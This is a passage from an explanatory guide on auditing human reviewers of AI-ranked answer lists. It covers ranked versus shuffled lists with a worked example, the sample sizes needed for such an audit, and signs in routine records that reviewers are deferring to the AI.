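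If the team is deciding whether to shuffle lists in everyday use, reviewers who get shuffled lists in the experiment should know that the order is random, because they would also know this in everyday use.

### A worked example

Suppose the sample has 1,000 cases. The AI's first pick is right in 750, the right answer is lower on the list in 150, and it is missing from the list in 100.

| | AI's first pick | Person with ranked list | Person with shuffled list |
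|---|---|---|---|
| Right first picks kept (of 750) | 750 | 720 | 690 |
| Losses | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Rescues (of 150) | 0 | 60 | 105 |
| Right answers in total | 750 (75.0%) | 780 (78.0%) | 795 (79.5%) |

With the ranked list, reviewers find 60 right answers that the AI ranked below first place and reject 30 of its correct first picks, for a net gain of 30 right answers over the AI alone. When the list is shuffled, they find 45 more of those lower-ranked answers but reject 30 more correct first picks, which adds 15 to the net gain.

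Which list is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If every wrong answer does the same harm, the shuffled list is better by 15 cases in 1,000, which may not be worth the extra reading time. The ranked list is better if a loss does more than one and a half times as much harm as a rescue prevents. That could happen if the cases the AI gets right tend to have the most at stake.

The list has no right answer in 100 of the cases, and neither arm gets any of those right. If reviewers can write their own answers, the team should keep a separate count of the cases in this group that they get right, because raising that number requires different changes from helping people choose among the candidates.

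Researchers who study reliance on AI often use a different measure. People first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two ratios for cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. If a person starts out wrong in 100 cases where the AI is right and switches to the AI's answer in 60, their relative AI reliance is 0.60. If they start out right in 50 cases where the AI is wrong and keep their answer in 40, their relative self-reliance is 0.80.

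Unlike rescues and losses, these ratios show how advice changed a person's own judgement. But asking for a first answer is a form of delayed reveal, so the results may not apply to reviewers who see the list from the start. The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the AI's first pick were both wrong and the person then found the right answer further down the list.

### How many cases the audit needs

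The totals for the ranked and shuffled lists differ by only 1.5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs

**7.85 × (0.780 × 0.220 + 0.795 × 0.205) / 0.015² ≈ 11,700**

cases in each arm. With 1,000 cases per arm, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +5 points, so the result says almost nothing about which list is better overall.

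The same 1,000 cases clearly show that reviewers behave differently. Rescues rise from 60 of 150 (40 percent) to 105 of 150 (70 percent), with a 95 percent interval for the rise of about 19 to 41 points. Losses rise from 4 to 8 percent of the AI's correct first picks, with an interval of about 1.6 to 6.4 points. Both changes are large compared with their margins of error, but they have opposite effects on the total.

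Reviewers are also easier to compare with the AI than with each other. The AI's first pick and the ranked-list arm cover the same cases, and their results differ in only 90 of them (60 rescues and 30 losses). The 3-point gain has a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 5 points, so 1,000 cases are enough to show that these reviewers improve on the AI's first pick.

The totals require fewer cases if both list arms use the same cases with different reviewers, because a hard case then affects both arms. If the two arms give different results on 20 percent of cases, about 7,000 cases are enough, instead of 11,700. These figures treat every judgement as independent. If a few reviewers make thousands of judgements each, the margins of error will be wider, and the team should calculate them from the differences between reviewers.

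Few teams can check 7,000 right answers, but a smaller audit can still guide a decision if the team agrees beforehand on how to weigh rescues against losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are, so another team's audit is a poor substitute for one's own.

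### Warning signs in everyday records

Between audits, a team can check its routine data for signs that reviewers have stopped adding much. These signs don't measure accuracy, but they can show where to look.

The most informative measure is how often people pick the first candidate when the team shuffles a small random share of lists. Suppose reviewers choose the first of four candidates 87 percent of the time on ranked lists and 80 percent of the time on shuffled ones. Without a position effect, the shuffled rate would be about 25 percent, so these reviewers are choosing largely by position. Even 200 shuffled lists are enough to tell 40 percent from 25 percent. The team can't tell from this rate why people favor the first candidate or how many mistakes result. If several answers are right, someone who accepts the first good one is still correct. A drop to 25 percent doesn't prove careful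 review either, because always picking the longest answer would produce the same rate.

A very fast choice can show that the reviewer hasn't read the whole list. Four answers of 150 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at a normal speed, so a reviewer who picks one after ten seconds can't have read them all. The choice may still be right, particularly if the AI usually ranks well or a test result shows which answer is correct. A slow choice may still be careless. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. However, people who took longer over the whole task were more accurate after adjustment for their background and attitudes.

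Near-total agreement with the AI is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI is. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) reports that two reviewers checked labels already attached to 200 conversations and marked the topic label as correct in 94 percent of their judgements. The labels may have been very good, or the reviewers may have deferred to them, and the paper acknowledges that seeing the labels first could have influenced the reviewers. In the worked example, if people with the ranked list accept the AI's first pick in 150 of the 250 cases where it is wrong, they agree with the AI 87 percent of the time, although it is right only 75 percent of the time. An independent check of 100 accepted picks would probably reveal the problem, since about 17 of them would be wrong. Lower agreement isn't automatically better, because people will sometimes replace a correct pick with a wrong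 one.

To tell whether it is suspicious that a reviewer never rejects a list, the team needs to know roughly how often the right answer is missing. With coverage of 0.90, a reviewer who has seen 1,000 lists has met about 100 with no right answer. If they rejected none, they accepted a wrong answer or wrote their own each time. After ten lists, there is a 35 percent chance that every list contained a right answer, so a lack of rejections means little. Reviewers may also avoid rejecting lists because of the interface, for example if they have to write a long explanation. To tell whether the cause is the interface or the reviewer's judgement, the team can make rejection as quick as acceptance for some reviewers, and include a few lists that it knows contain only wrong candidates.
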